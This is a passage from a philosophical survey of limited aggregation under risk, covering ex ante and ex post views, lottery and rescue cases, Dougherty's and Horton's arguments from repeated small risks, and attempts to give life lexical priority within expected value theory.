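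The views differ in how they treat independent and shared risks. In one case, the forty million Californians are under guns, each of which has an independent one-in-forty-million chance of firing. In the other, forty million Californians are exposed to a gas that has a one-in-forty-million chance of turning toxic and killing them all. In both cases, each person has the same chance of death and the expected number of deaths is one. A rescuer can either remove the risk or save Bob's leg. As before, a death counts for 100 and a leg for 20, and each is relevant to the other.

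| View | Guns (independent risk) | Gas (shared risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone's claim | The worst-off Californian has a claim of 63, so protect California | The worst-off Californian has a claim of 0.0000025, so save Bob's leg |
| Outcome by outcome | The weighted claims come to 100 against 20, so protect California | The weighted claims come to 100 against 20, so protect California |
| Actual victim | Protect California if any gun will fire, and otherwise save the leg | Protect California if the gas will turn toxic, and otherwise save the leg |

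Reibetanz would presumably save the leg in both cases, since neither makes a death certain.

With the guns, the person who fares worst has a claim of 63, because there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one death, and the person who fares second worst has a claim of 26. With the gas, everyone lives or dies together, so the person who fares worst has no greater chance of death than anyone else. The forty million claims still add up to 100, but each is far too small to be relevant to the loss of a leg.

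Steuwer thinks this is a serious problem for the someone's-claim view. Its supporters want to treat a death as equally bad however many other people die, which suggests treating the guns and the gas alike. Otsuka himself wants to prevent the greatest expected harm when neither the number of victims nor their identities are known. But to get that result in the gas case, he would have to weigh the sum of forty million tiny claims against Bob's leg, much as one might weigh the viewers' total annoyance against the worker's pain.

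Otsuka could reply that even a tiny chance of death differs in kind from missing some football. Steuwer notes that a supporter of the ex ante reading could say the same, and would then have less reason to switch to the ex post reading. Another response is to accept that the guns are worse. Victor Tadros compares an act that is certain to kill one person with one that has a 25 per cent chance of killing nobody, a 50 per cent chance of killing one person and a 25 per cent chance of killing two. He prefers the second act because he thinks we have a special reason to avoid a situation in which someone is sure to die. Steuwer finds this hard to reconcile with respect for each victim, since one person's death is no less of a loss to them when someone else dies too.

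The someone's-claim view also makes the answer depend on who decides. In another of Steuwer's cases, a pollutant will make every Californian lose a little finger unless the authorities add a chemical to the water. The chemical gives each person an independent one-in-forty-million risk of death. If the state government decides for everyone, there is a 63 per cent chance that someone will die, which is a much stronger objection than the loss of a finger. But in Santa Barbara County, which has about 450,000 residents, that chance is just over 1 per cent. If that is small enough, the county may use the chemical, and so may every other authority of that size or smaller. Their residents would then face the same individual risks that the state government was not permitted to impose.

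The outcome-by-outcome view gives equal weight to the guns and the gas. It also favours New York over Texas, because the New Yorkers' claims are relevant in the outcome where the disaster happens, and together they outweigh the Texans' claims even after discounting. Francis observes that most ex post views agree with the ex ante reading that the rescuer should save the Texans, so we cannot infer what a view implies about small chances of death from the label "ex post".

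The actual-victim view cannot guide the rescuer, because she does not know whether a gun will fire. Some philosophers, notably Judith Jarvis Thomson, accept that whether an act is permissible can depend on facts that nobody could have known.

### Anne in the mineshaft

That leaves the outcome-by-outcome view as the most promising of the three. Steuwer argues that its supporters face a dilemma when they test claims for relevance. They can compare a claim only with others in the same possible outcome, or with claims in other outcomes as well.

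Suppose we compare claims only within an outcome. Anne, a miner, is stuck in a mineshaft, and a rescue team can either bring her up or use the money to cure a very large number of sore throats. If she is certain to survive until the team reaches her, limited aggregation requires them to save her. But although the team heard signs of life a few seconds ago, there is a 1 per cent chance that she will be dead by the time they arrive. Let a sore throat count for 0.01.

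Anne's claim makes the sore throats irrelevant if she is alive, but if she is dead she has no claim, so the sore throats count. Weighted by probability, her claim is worth 99 and each sore throat is worth 0.0001. A million sore throats are worth 100, which is more than her claim, so the team should leave her to die.

A smaller doubt would only increase the number of sore throats needed, and in any real rescue there is some chance that help will come too late. The guns lead to the same result. There is a 37 per cent chance that none will fire, so curing a little over 27,000 headaches would outweigh protecting California. A view with these implications would hardly ever limit aggregation in practice.

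The natural remedy is to compare each claim with the strongest competing claim in any possible outcome. The sore throats then remain irrelevant even if Anne turns out to be dead. Steuwer connects this with Kamm's idea that it would be disrespectful to bring up a sore throat when someone's life is at stake. But suppose the team has heard nothing for a long time and is very unlikely to find Anne alive. The money could instead relieve moderate chronic pain for a large group of people, though such pain is not relevant when compared with a death that is certain. Under this rule, the possibility that Anne is alive makes their pain irrelevant, so the team must try to rescue her however slim the chance.

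A further refinement discounts claims by the probability of their outcomes before comparing them. Anne's claim then weakens as her chances fall, which seems right. Steuwer tests the refinement with a sinking ship. At most one of the 10,000 people on board is still alive, nobody knows who, and there is an even chance that they are all dead. Each person's claim is therefore worth 0.005 (100 divided by 20,000). A headache in the outcome in which everyone is dead is worth the same, 0.01 times one-half, so it is clearly relevant. Together, the claims of the people on board are worth 50, and a little over 10,000 such headaches would outweigh them. Yet if the only possible survivor were one named sailor, his claim alone would be worth 50, and no number of headaches could outweigh it.

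A defender might say that this divides the possibilities too finely. If it does not matter who the survivor is, there is just one outcome in which someone is alive, with a probability of one-half. Steuwer has two replies. One is that the defender assumes what the ex post theorist set out to prove. In Teresa's case, merging the possibilities would mean that the risky medicine was not risky, because one boy was certain to get 1 and the other 0.65. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve instead start from two different possibilities and argue that the boys' identities make no difference.

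His other reply is that the possibilities are sometimes really different. Suppose each of the 10,000 people would suffer a different harm, ranging from the loss of a limb to death. If everyone stood to lose a limb, the defender could merge the outcomes and send the rescuers. But if some would suffer something worse, the outcomes differ in a way that matters, so the defender has to discount each harm separately and conclude that the rescuers should stay at home.

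The defender could still merge them by saying that there is an even chance of sparing someone at least the mildest harm on the list. In Steuwer's example, ten possible harms with claims ranging from 1 down to 0.55 are set against many people with claims of 0.1, and a claim is irrelevant to any claim at least six times as strong. A rescue has an even chance of achieving nothing, so 0.55 is halved to 0.275 and 0.1 to 0.05. The ratio is only 5.5, so the smaller claims count. Against a named person with a claim of 0.6, the ratio would be exactly six and the smaller claims would not count, even though nine of the ten possible harms on the ship are at least as bad as hers.

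The two sides of the dilemma are not equally damaging. Almost nobody who accepts limited aggregation could let Anne die over a 1 per cent doubt. The ship is a problem mainly for ex post theorists, who adopted their view in order to treat named and unnamed victims alike but reach the same answer here as Frick's version of the ex ante reading.

They could restrict their view to cases in which every possible outcome favours the same choice, where the principle of full information applies. Steuwer accepts that this is coherent but finds it unsatisfying, because such a theory would give no guidance in any of his rescue cases.

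### Francis's three lotteries

Francis argues that ex post views fail to respect the separateness of persons, which was the reason for limiting aggregation. In each of his three cases, a rescuer can either stop a lottery or prevent 99 million other people from each breaking a finger. The lottery has 100 million tickets, and anyone who holds the winning ticket dies.

- In Fair Lottery, ninety-nine million people hold one ticket each.
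- In Unfair Lottery, Ted holds ninety-nine million tickets and nobody else takes part.
- In Single-Person Fair Lottery, Bill holds one ticket and nobody else takes part.

Francis assumes that a broken finger is irrelevant to an almost certain death, but that ninety-nine million broken fingers would outweigh a death if they counted. He also relies on the individualist restriction, under which the strength and relevance of a claim cannot depend on how many equally strong claims it competes with, provided there is at least one, or on whether the rescuer can satisfy it together with other claims.

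1. The rescuer must save Ted in Unfair Lottery, because his chance of death is 99 per cent and the broken fingers are irrelevant to it.
2. A death is equally likely in Fair Lottery, so on an ex post view the rescuer must stop that lottery too. The broken fingers must therefore be irrelevant there as well, or they would win.
3. In Single-Person Fair Lottery, the rescuer may prevent the broken fingers. People may drive someone with a broken finger to hospital, although this puts pedestrians at a tiny risk of death. The broken fingers are therefore relevant to Bill's claim.
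4. Each person in Fair Lottery faces the same risk as Bill. By the individualist restriction, each has a claim of the same strength, and broken fingers that are relevant to one such claim are relevant to ninety-nine million of them.
5. Only individuals have claims, so there is no other claim against death in Fair Lottery.
6. The broken fingers are therefore relevant in Fair Lottery, which contradicts the second step.

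The outcome-by-outcome view avoids the contradiction only by giving up the first step. In the 1 per cent of cases in which none of Ted's tickets wins, the broken fingers face no competing claim, and there are enough of them to outweigh Ted's claim even after discounting, just as the sore throats outweighed Anne's.

A supporter of the someone's-claim view will object to the fifth step that Fair Lottery contains a strong claim, held by whoever is going to die. Francis replies that nobody in the lottery can hold this claim. Suppose it is already settled, though nobody knows it, that Bill's number will come up. Now suppose Bill has the same ticket in the single-person lottery. If his claim is still strong there, the strength of a claim depends on facts that the rescuer cannot know, and she can no longer use the theory to decide what to do. If it is not, his claim in Fair Lottery was strong only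 because other people were also at risk, which violates the individualist restriction. The same argument applies to everyone else in the lottery.

If the draw is truly random, the defender can give a subtler reply: it may be definitely true that someone has a strong claim, but not definitely true of any particular person. Francis accepts that respect for the separateness of persons does not rule this out. But Bill definitely lacks a strong claim when he is the only person in the lottery, since otherwise it would be unclear whether anyone may drive to the hospital. The same is true of Ted with a single ticket, and of each of the others in turn. By the individualist restriction, each of the ninety-nine million still definitely lacks a strong claim when they all enter together, so it cannot be true that one of them has it.

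The defender can also propose assigning claims by description instead of by name, to people such as "the person who loses most if the lottery goes ahead" and "the person who loses second most". This immediately produces a strong claim. Francis replies that when the rescuer and everyone at risk have the same information, each person's claim should match that person's own view of the danger. No one in Fair Lottery with a single ticket would think she had a 99 per cent chance of death.

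He has no general answer for cases in which people know different things. In his example, a virus will kill Superman and cause everyone else in a city substantial harm that falls just short of being relevant to death. The rescuer knows that Superman is either Clark Kent or Bruce Wayne, but not which. If she assigns claims by legal name, Clark Kent and Bruce Wayne each have an even chance of death, so she should cure the others. If she assigns a claim to Superman, he is certain to die, so she should cure him.

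### Giving up the individualist restriction

An ex post theorist has to reject one of the premises. If the theorist denies that the rescuer may prevent the broken fingers in Bill's case, that would also rule out the drive to the hospital. Reibetanz could deny that the fair and unfair lotteries are alike, because a death in Fair Lottery is not quite certain. But then selling the last million tickets to a million more people would reverse the answer, even though it would raise the chance of a death only from 99 to 100 per cent.

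The individualist restriction is the most plausible premise to reject. Francis suggests rejecting it to anyone who still believes that no number of trivial harms can outweigh a statistical death. An ex post theorist can use Rüger's reply to Frick, that adding up small risks of death is less objectionable than adding up headaches, to conclude that the restriction is too strong.

Francis thinks that giving up the requirement that each claim qualify on its own strength, without help from the others, has a serious drawback. Someone who believes in full aggregation will say that a million headaches should count because together they are worse than a death, and Francis cannot see how to answer this without the requirement.

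The defender seems able to compare single people within each possible outcome instead. However many people have headaches, no outcome contains anyone who suffers more than a headache, whereas in 99 per cent of the outcomes of Fair Lottery someone dies. This keeps much of the original idea, but the people with broken fingers may still feel wronged. If Bill had been alone in the lottery, his risk would not have been enough to stop the rescuer from helping them. It is enough only because millions of other people hold tickets, none of whom is in greater danger than Bill.

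The defender must also decide whether the broken fingers count in the 1 per cent of outcomes in which nobody dies. If they do, they prevail there, as the sore throats did against Anne. If a possible death in the other outcomes makes them irrelevant, the defender has to say how probable that death must be, and why a risk spread over millions of people should pass the test when Bill's does not.

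## Small risks taken many times

In Francis's lotteries, the rescuer makes a single decision that affects millions of people. The same risks can also add up over many separate decisions. A man who drives a friend to the airport so that she can avoid the subway slightly raises her chance of dying, and almost everyone thinks this is permissible. Yet if people give enough such lifts, someone will die so that many others can avoid a minor inconvenience, which is the kind of exchange that limited aggregation is supposed to rule out.

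Suppose that each decision exposes a different person to an independent one-in-a-million risk of death. Over a million decisions, the expected number of deaths is one. The chance that nobody dies is 0.999999<sup>1,000,000</sup>, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one death is about 63 per cent.

| Number of decisions | Expected deaths | Chance of at least one death |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
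| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 5,000,000 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

Each passenger faces the same small risk, but by the time ten million have travelled, it is almost certain that at least one has died.

### Dougherty's two antidotes

The philosopher Alastair Norcross used similar numbers in 1998 to argue that enough headaches are worse than a death. He thinks one death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death, since the chance that none of them would die is below 1 per cent. He also thinks it is better for all five million to run that risk than to have a day-long headache, since any of them could sensibly take such a risk by driving to a pharmacy for a painkiller. It follows that one death is better than five million headaches.

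This argument ranks outcomes as better or worse and assumes that the ranking is transitive, so that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second better than a third, the first is better than the third. Many opponents of aggregation do not accept that ethics works this way. Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, therefore rebuilds the argument using only claims about what a person may do. He argues that two attractive principles are inconsistent:

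- **Many-Few:** a person may not provide small benefits to many people rather than save someone else's life.
- **Risk Tolerance:** a person may expose someone to a negligible risk of death in order to give that same person a small benefit.

Both principles apply only when other things are equal. Dougherty's example is a patient who has swallowed a poison that causes a headache and then death. A doctor can bring only one of two antidotes. The reliable antidote is certain to save the patient's life but won't cure the headache. The chancy antidote will almost certainly save the patient and cure the headache, but it has a tiny chance of doing nothing. Dougherty sets this chance at one in a billion and invites anyone who finds that too high to pick a smaller number. The argument below uses a chance of one in a million.

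1. The doctor may bring the chancy antidote to one patient. This follows from Risk Tolerance.
2. If she may bring it to one patient, she may bring it to each patient in a sequence of any length.
3. In a long enough sequence, it is nearly certain that about one patient in a million will die and that the others will lose their headaches.
4. The doctor may therefore make this distribution of harms and benefits nearly certain.
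5. If it is wrong to bring about a distribution, it is also wrong to make it nearly certain.
6. The doctor may therefore bring about a distribution in which one person dies for every 999,999 people who lose a headache, which contradicts Many-Few.

The third step relies on the law of large numbers, by which the proportion of failures in a long series of cases is very likely to be close to the probability of failure in each case. A million patients are too few, since there is a 37 per cent chance that they all survive. With ten billion patients, the expected number of deaths is 10,000, and there is about a 95 per cent chance that the actual number is between 9,800 and 10,200. Many-Few forbids every result in that range, so the step does not require predicting the exact number.

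### Objections to Dougherty's argument

One response is to reject the second step and say that a doctor may take a tiny risk once but not a million times. Derek Parfit held that people can usually ignore a very small chance, but not when they will take it very often or when it affects very many people. Dougherty thinks this response misunderstands independent risks. Suppose someone leaves home and wonders whether the gas is still on. Whether she should go back depends on the danger and inconvenience that day, not on whether she went back last week or will go back next week.

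He concludes that when a risky act affects only one person, whether it is permissible depends only on its possible or actual effects on that person. The doctor's earlier doses do not affect the next patient, so they cannot make the next dose wrong.

Repetition does matter when each act changes the danger of the others, which does not happen with the antidotes. Dougherty imagines a sinking ship with two lifeboats. One is safe but slow, and the children aboard will be tired and hungry by the time it lands. The other is fast, but has a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of sinking with one child aboard, and this chance doubles with each additional child. If the highest acceptable risk is one in 30 million, two children may take the fast boat, but a third would raise the risk to one in 25 million.

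Another response separates objective chance from ignorance, as Steuwer does. If the laws of nature already settle which doses will fail, the doctor takes no objective risk with most of her patients. Someone could then forbid even tiny objective risks and still allow car journeys, because their results are already settled. Dougherty replies that blame depends on a person's evidence. A man who poisons someone's tea is blameless if he had no way of knowing that the sugar packet contained poison. By the same standard, if it is wrong to take an objective risk of a certain size, people deserve blame for taking what looks to them like a risk of that size. Drivers would then be acting permissibly but would still deserve blame for every lift they gave, so the response would do little to defend ordinary life.

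The response closest to Frick's theory is Dougherty's Ex Ante View. It allows letting someone die for the sake of many small benefits only when doing so is in everyone's expected interest at the time. The doctor may give the chancy antidote to every patient, since each gains in expectation. But she may not abandon one dying person to cure a billion headaches, because that is not in the dying person's expected interest.

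Against this, Dougherty imagines a roulette wheel with a billion slots, each leading to a different poisoned person. A rescuer can fill every slot with a vial that saves the recipient's life but leaves the headache. Alternatively, she can fill all but one slot with vials that also cure the headache, and a truly random spin will decide who gets nothing. Dougherty thinks the second option is plainly wrong, even though it is in everyone's expected interest if curing a headache is worth a one-in-a-billion risk of death. Like the one-button version of the medical experiments, it would also pass Frick's Decomposition Test.

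Anyone who agrees with him about the wheel must still explain why separate doses of the chancy antidote are acceptable. The wheel makes one death certain, and five billion doses, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing, would make at least one death 99.3 per cent likely. Rejecting the Ex Ante View therefore doesn't resolve the original conflict.

Dougherty does not say which principle to give up. People may be wrong about Many-Few because they cannot imagine a billion headaches. They may also be wrong about Risk Tolerance, because a one-in-a-billion risk feels the same as no risk and because they feel psychological pressure to approve of what they already do. But without Risk Tolerance, it would be wrong to offer a friend a lift or serve a guest raw fish.

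### Horton's corridor

Dougherty's antidote benefits the same person it puts at risk. Horton (2020) uses a related argument in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* to reach a stronger conclusion. He argues that no adequate version of limited aggregation is possible and that the only plausible response is to accept full aggregation.

Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, sets out Horton's argument in detail, using slightly altered cases in which one person gets the benefit and another bears the risk. With a million people in place of Wu's "zillion", the cases are these:

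- In Single Snap, a rescuer can cure one person's headache by snapping her fingers, but doing so creates a one-in-a-million chance that someone else will die.
- In Mass Snap, she can cure a million people's headaches by snapping her fingers, but one random member of another group of a million will then die.
- In Corridor, she must walk past a million buttons. Each button cures one person's headache and gives someone else one of the million tickets in a lottery. At the end, a random draw picks one ticket, and anyone who holds it dies.

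Most people would say the rescuer may snap her fingers in Single Snap, just as she may drive out to buy someone aspirin. Limited aggregation forbids her to snap them in Mass Snap, at least if a death counts in full even when nobody knows who the victim will be. Corridor connects the two cases.

1. In Single Snap, the rescuer may snap her fingers.
2. Pressing any one button in Corridor has the same effects as snapping in Single Snap, and the other buttons do not change those effects. She may therefore press each button. Wu calls this principle Moral Equivalence.
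3. If she may make each choice in a series, she may make the whole series of choices. She may therefore press every button. Wu calls this Individual Choices to Sequences.
4. If she may choose one sequence over another, she may also choose the outcome of the first over the outcome of the second when a single act would produce either. Wu calls this Sequences to Outcomes.
5. If she presses every button, a million people lose their headaches and one random person dies. Snapping in Mass Snap has the same outcome, so she may snap there too.

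The conclusion contradicts what limited aggregation implies about Mass Snap. Once she has pressed every button, every ticket has a holder, so a death is certain. Horton therefore does not need Dougherty's premise about near certainty.

Full aggregation gives consistent answers. If, as before, a death counts for 100 and a headache for 0.01, each button does 0.01 of good and 0.0001 of expected harm (100 divided by a million). A million buttons do 10,000 of good and 100 of expected harm. If pressing one button is worthwhile, so is pressing all of them, and so is snapping in Mass Snap. If headaches were so trivial that pressing all the buttons was wrong, pressing one would be wrong too.

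### Lives, arms and fingers

Wu replies that risk has nothing to do with the conflict. He assumes a version of limited aggregation on which 20 arms outweigh a life and 20 fingers outweigh an arm, but no number of fingers outweighs a life. In his example, a rescuer knows that she will face three choices on three days, and each choice affects different people.

| Day | First option | Second option | What limited aggregation requires |
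|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Save 2 lives | Save 40 arms | Save the arms |
| Tuesday | Save 80 arms | Save 1,600 fingers | Save the fingers |
| Wednesday | Save 3,200 fingers | Save 1 life | Save the life |

If the rescuer makes the required choice each day, she saves one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers. Making the opposite choice each day would save twice as many of each. If she could choose between these two totals in a single act, then on any sensible view she should save the larger. Yet Horton's principles imply that she may choose the smaller.

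No fixed set of weights could lead to these three choices. If 20 fingers outweigh an arm and 20 arms outweigh a life, then 400 fingers outweigh a life, and the rescuer should save the 3,200 fingers on Wednesday. Limited aggregation instead ranks the options in a cycle, with the arms above the lives, the fingers above the arms, and the lives above the fingers.

Wu takes these exchange rates from an earlier paper in which Horton argues that limited aggregation faces a dilemma. According to Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, one side of the dilemma is that two losing groups can win when combined. The other side is that a losing group can overtake a winning one despite gaining fewer and weaker claims. Hart thinks limited aggregation can survive the dilemma.

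### Whether the principles about sequences are true

Limited aggregation conflicts with Horton's principles even in cases without risk, so its supporters must reject at least one of those principles. Wu offers three examples to show that supporters have reasons to do so that do not depend on limited aggregation.

In the first, a person has no preference between coffee and tea, even when one of them comes with a dollar. On Monday he can have coffee and a dollar, or tea alone. On Tuesday he can have tea and a dollar, or coffee alone. He may choose the tea on Monday and the coffee on Tuesday, but that leaves him with both drinks and no money, when he could have had both drinks and two dollars. In a single choice between those outcomes, he should take the money.

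In the second example, a person can spare a hundred strangers an hour of great pain by suffering for one more second. Wu thinks that the person must accept each extra second, but that morality cannot require her to suffer for decades, however many people this would help. His figure of 20,000 choices adds up to only five and a half hours of pain, and it would take about 1.6 billion choices to reach fifty years.

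The third example is a machine, first described by the philosopher Warren Quinn, that gives a person electric shocks. He can turn the dial a thousand times, and each turn raises the pain by a barely noticeable amount and earns him $10,000. Every turn seems worth taking, but together they leave him with $10 million and excruciating pain. If he could choose between that outcome and no shocks at all, he should choose no shocks.

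Wu thinks the principles fail in these cases because they combine two ways of making decisions over time. A person taking what he calls the Immediate Perspective considers only the effects of her current choice, including effects on her later options. A person taking the Planning Perspective compares the outcomes of all the sequences of choices open to her and follows the best one. Moral Equivalence fits the Immediate Perspective because it treats each button as a separate decision, while Sequences to Outcomes fits the Planning Perspective. In ordinary cases the two perspectives lead to the same choices, and Wu suggests this is why people assume both always apply.

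A supporter of limited aggregation can choose either perspective. Wu defends the immediate one by arguing that people's interests give no reason for an act that cannot affect those interests. If someone will be able to improve David Attenborough's lunch next Sunday whatever she does on Monday, his lunch gives her no reason to do anything on Monday. Likewise, the people the rescuer could help on Wednesday give her no reason to save lives instead of arms on Monday.

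A defence of the Planning Perspective would start from a case where a friend asks the man on Monday to promise not to improve the lunch. The man then has some reason to refuse, even though the promise would not change his power over the lunch. So later choices can sometimes give a person reasons now.

Horton objects to both perspectives. In Wu's version of his first objection, the rescuer can also choose either three-day total at once on Monday. On the Immediate Perspective, she must then choose the larger total, although without this option she would have had to reach the smaller one by stages. In the second objection, she has a weak heart and may die after Monday. On the Planning Perspective, she should save the two lives if she will live until Wednesday and the 40 arms if she will not, so whom she should save depends on her own health. Wu answers that Horton's objection to each perspective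 assumes the other perspective. Someone who has settled on one perspective therefore need not be troubled by both objections.

Wu's reply only partly succeeds. He shows that the conflict does not depend on risk, but a supporter of full aggregation can use Wu's case of lives, arms and fingers as another argument against limited aggregation. The reply therefore needs independent reasons to doubt Horton's principles, and some of Wu's three examples provide better reasons than others.

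Horton's argument also works with the weaker assumption that if the rescuer *must* make each choice in a series, then she *may* choose the combined outcome. The drinks are not a counterexample to this assumption, because nobody has to choose the drinks without the money. The seconds of pain are not one either, because a person may suffer for decades to help strangers even if she does not have to. The only remaining counterexample is the shock machine, and Wu admits that cyclical preferences of this kind are far more controversial than limited aggregation.

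The weaker assumption is enough for Horton's argument if the rescuer must cure the headache in Single Snap. Aggregate Relevant Claims appears to require this, since the claim to escape a headache is stronger than the other person's discounted claim. Wu thinks it would be arbitrary to accept the weaker assumption while rejecting the stronger ones. But there is a good reason to accept it, because without it a person who knew everything that lay ahead could do what morality required at every step and thereby bring about an outcome that morality forbade her to choose.

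On Wu's Immediate Perspective, the rescuer in Corridor presses every button, and someone dies so that a million people can lose their headaches. On the Planning Perspective, she has to stop somewhere. If she may accept at most a 1 per cent chance of a death, she can press 10,000 buttons and must leave the other 990,000 people with their headaches, although curing any one of them would be no more dangerous than curing the first. Lazar accepts a requirement that covers a whole series of choices, but it would not obviously apply if a million different people each had one button, unless there was some reason to pool their contributions.

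### Deaths from in-flight entertainment

Francis rejects a different step in Horton's argument. He thinks enough trivial harms can outweigh a death when nobody is at more than a tiny risk. Suppose one Californian will be chosen at random and killed, and everyone in Texas will have a migraine. A rescuer can prevent either the death or the migraines. If there are enough Texans, both the standard ex ante reading and Francis's own view favour preventing the migraines. The same reasoning would allow the rescuer to snap her fingers in Mass Snap, so Corridor no longer leads to a contradiction.

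Horton finds it bizarre to give a named person's life absolute priority over migraines but let migraines outweigh the life of someone not yet known. Francis replies that only the named person has a powerful complaint, since each Californian faces at most a tiny risk before the draw. As in Fair Lottery, the individualist restriction then implies that this risk cannot make the migraines irrelevant just because many people share it.

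Horton also argues that this position undermines the belief that made limited aggregation attractive, namely that no number of trivial harms can outweigh a death. Francis answers that people hold this belief firmly only about identified deaths, and supports this with an example about the screens airlines provide for passengers.

Making in-flight entertainment systems causes air pollution, and one estimate is that outdoor air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015. The market for these systems is worth between $3 billion and $10 billion a year, or roughly 0.003 to 0.01 per cent of the world economy. If pollution is proportional to economic activity, making them kills between 100 and 330 people a year. Francis says the true figure could be very different, but he thinks it extremely plausible that at least one person has died as a result. The benefit to each passenger is trivial compared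 with a death, yet it is far from obvious that manufacturers should stop making the systems.

He then changes the example so that manufacturing unavoidably leaks a chemical into the water supply instead of polluting the air. Every year, the leak will kill several known people who have a rare allergy. It now seems much more plausible that production should stop, even though "several" may be far fewer than 330.

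The comparison supports Francis's claim that people react differently to identified and statistical deaths, but it is weaker evidence that they are right to do so. The deaths from pollution are hard to trace to any manufacturer, their number is a rough guess, and people are used to living with pollution. Any of these facts could explain the different reactions. Dougherty notes that people are under pressure to approve of what they already do, which could also explain them.

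Norcross had used a similar example to argue for the opposite conclusion, that people do not really believe that trivial benefits can never outweigh a death. Francis can resist this conclusion only if the difference between identified and statistical deaths matters morally, and he relies on the individualist restriction to argue that it does. Someone who rejects the restriction, as many ex post theorists have reason to do, could conclude that airlines should do without the screens.

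## Giving life priority within expected value theory

On the views discussed so far, a life takes priority over headaches because of the claims people have. Another approach bases the priority on the value of outcomes. On this approach, an outcome in which someone dies is worse than one in which any number of people have headaches, and risk is handled by expected value theory. An act's expected value is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of the value of each outcome multiplied by that outcome's probability. According to the theory, we should choose the act with the highest expected value.

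Philosophers call a priority lexical when one consideration takes precedence over any amount of another. Several critics argue that lexical priorities make no sense once outcomes are uncertain.

### Infinite weight and cut-offs

The simplest way to give life lexical priority is to treat a death as infinitely bad and a headache as finitely bad. Any act that carries a chance of death then has an expected value of minus infinity, which makes it worse than any act that risks only headaches. A rescuer must therefore let a billion people have headaches to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance that somebody dies.

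If death has a value of minus infinity, all acts that carry some chance of death tie. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* describes a doctor with three drugs that would cure a fatal disease. The first has a 20 per cent chance of killing the patient, the second a 1 per cent chance, and the third a one-in-100-million chance. The doctor should obviously use the third, but all three have an expected value of minus infinity.

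Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that believers in lexical priority have three options, none of which works. They can let the higher consideration win whenever there is any chance that it is at stake. Someone who thinks that a great work of art outranks any number of modest improvements to people's lives would then give nothing to the poor, because almost anyone might produce a masterpiece with enough training. They can instead apply the priority only when the higher consideration is certain to be at stake, but then it would hardly ever apply. Finally, they can set a cut-off below which a risk loses its priority.

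In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argue against cut-offs. In their example, a skier is endangering several people's lives. A bystander can save them only by killing the skier, but does not know whether he is endangering them intentionally. Jackson and Smith assume that someone who accepts absolute prohibitions would forbid killing the skier if he is doing so unintentionally.

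Suppose the cut-off is 5 per cent, and two such skiers threaten different groups. Each skier has an independent 4 per cent chance of being innocent. The bystander may kill either one. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 7.84 per cent (1 − 0.96<sup>2</sup>), so she may not kill both. Huemer thinks this violates an obvious principle: if she may do the first act whether or not she does the second, and the second whether or not she does the first, then she may do both. The principle does not apply to a bomb that she can defuse by cutting either of two wires but that explodes if she cuts both, because each cut changes the effect of the other.

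A defender could say that the acts are not independent and that the cut-off applies to their combined risk. Huemer replies with the example of criminal trials. Suppose courts convict people only when the chance of innocence is one in 20,000, a thousandth of the cut-off. A million such convictions would still punish about 50 innocent people, so the rule would forbid almost any large justice system. Suppose instead that jurors counted only the risks they had taken themselves. A jury that had already convicted someone with a 4 per cent chance of innocence would then need to be 99 per cent sure of the next defendant's guilt, while a new jury would need to be only 95 per cent sure.

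The cut-off could also apply to each possible victim separately, much as the ex ante reading assesses each person's claim. Huemer imagines a soldier who has two ways to end a war, each of which would save many more lives than it takes. He can shoot a man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being a non-combatant, or he can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. With a cut-off of 10 per cent, he may not shoot the man but may destroy the city, because no civilian faces more than a 10 per cent risk.

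Huemer recommends giving up lexical priority. If a reason has a finite weight when it certainly applies, a 1 per cent chance that it applies has 1 per cent of that weight. He thinks that enough of any lesser good could then outweigh the reason.

### Ranked values and a flexible cut-off

In *Morality Under Risk* (2018), Lee-Stronach tries to keep lexical priority without infinite values, an approach he had already defended in an article, *Moral priorities under risk* (2017). In his example, an official can raise the speed limit for self-driving cars. Passengers would enjoy the ride slightly more, but some pedestrians might misjudge the cars' speed and die. The official believes that no amount of passenger satisfaction could justify a pedestrian's death.

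Lee-Stronach gives each outcome two scores, one for safety and one for satisfaction. The official compares expected safety first and uses satisfaction only to break ties. Suppose pedestrians have a 5 per cent chance of being careless whatever she does, and their carelessness would reduce safety by 1,000 units at the higher speed and 2 at the current one. The expected losses are 50 and 0.1 units, so she should keep the current limit. Unlike infinite values, the two scores let her tell a large risk from a small one.

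But exact ties are rare, so satisfaction would almost never matter. Lee-Stronach therefore adds a cut-off. The official should ignore any possibility that is much less likely than the most likely alternative. The right cut-off is the one that would produce the best expected results if she followed it as a rule, given the stakes, the quality of her information, her abilities and the time available.

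In his illustration, raising the limit would make pedestrians so alert that the chance of carelessness falls to 0.1 per cent. If the official keeps the current limit, the chance is 45 per cent. The possible losses are still 1,000 from raising the limit and 2 from keeping it, so the expected losses are 1 and 0.9. With a cut-off at odds of 1 to 99, the official ignores the 0.1 per cent chance and raises the limit.

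Lee-Stronach chose these numbers only to show how the rule works, but they lead the official to choose the option with the greater expected loss of safety. This is a problem because safety is supposed to be her first priority. He could reply that such high stakes call for a lower cut-off. He also accepts that his justification depends on human limitations. Someone who could reason accurately about tiny probabilities would not need to ignore them, and for that person satisfaction would again almost never matter.

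He answers that the problem of paired acts depends on describing the possibilities in two different ways. In the skiers case, the bystander could consider each skier's innocence separately. The most likely possibility is that neither is innocent, at 92.16 per cent. The chance that only the first is innocent is 3.84 per cent, which is 24 times less likely. If she ignores any possibility at least 19 times less likely than the leading one (odds of 5 to 95), she may kill both skiers. But if she asks whether anyone is innocent, the odds are about 1 to 12, which is too high to ignore, so she may not kill both. Either description gives a definite answer, so the contradiction disappears once she chooses one.

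Lee-Stronach leaves the choice of description to the underlying moral theory. He thinks fairness to particular people or groups usually calls for considering their risks separately. A danger that threatens everyone equally, such as a nuclear disaster, may call for considering only whether it will happen. This is close to the disagreement between the ex ante and ex post readings, so using ranked scores does not settle it.

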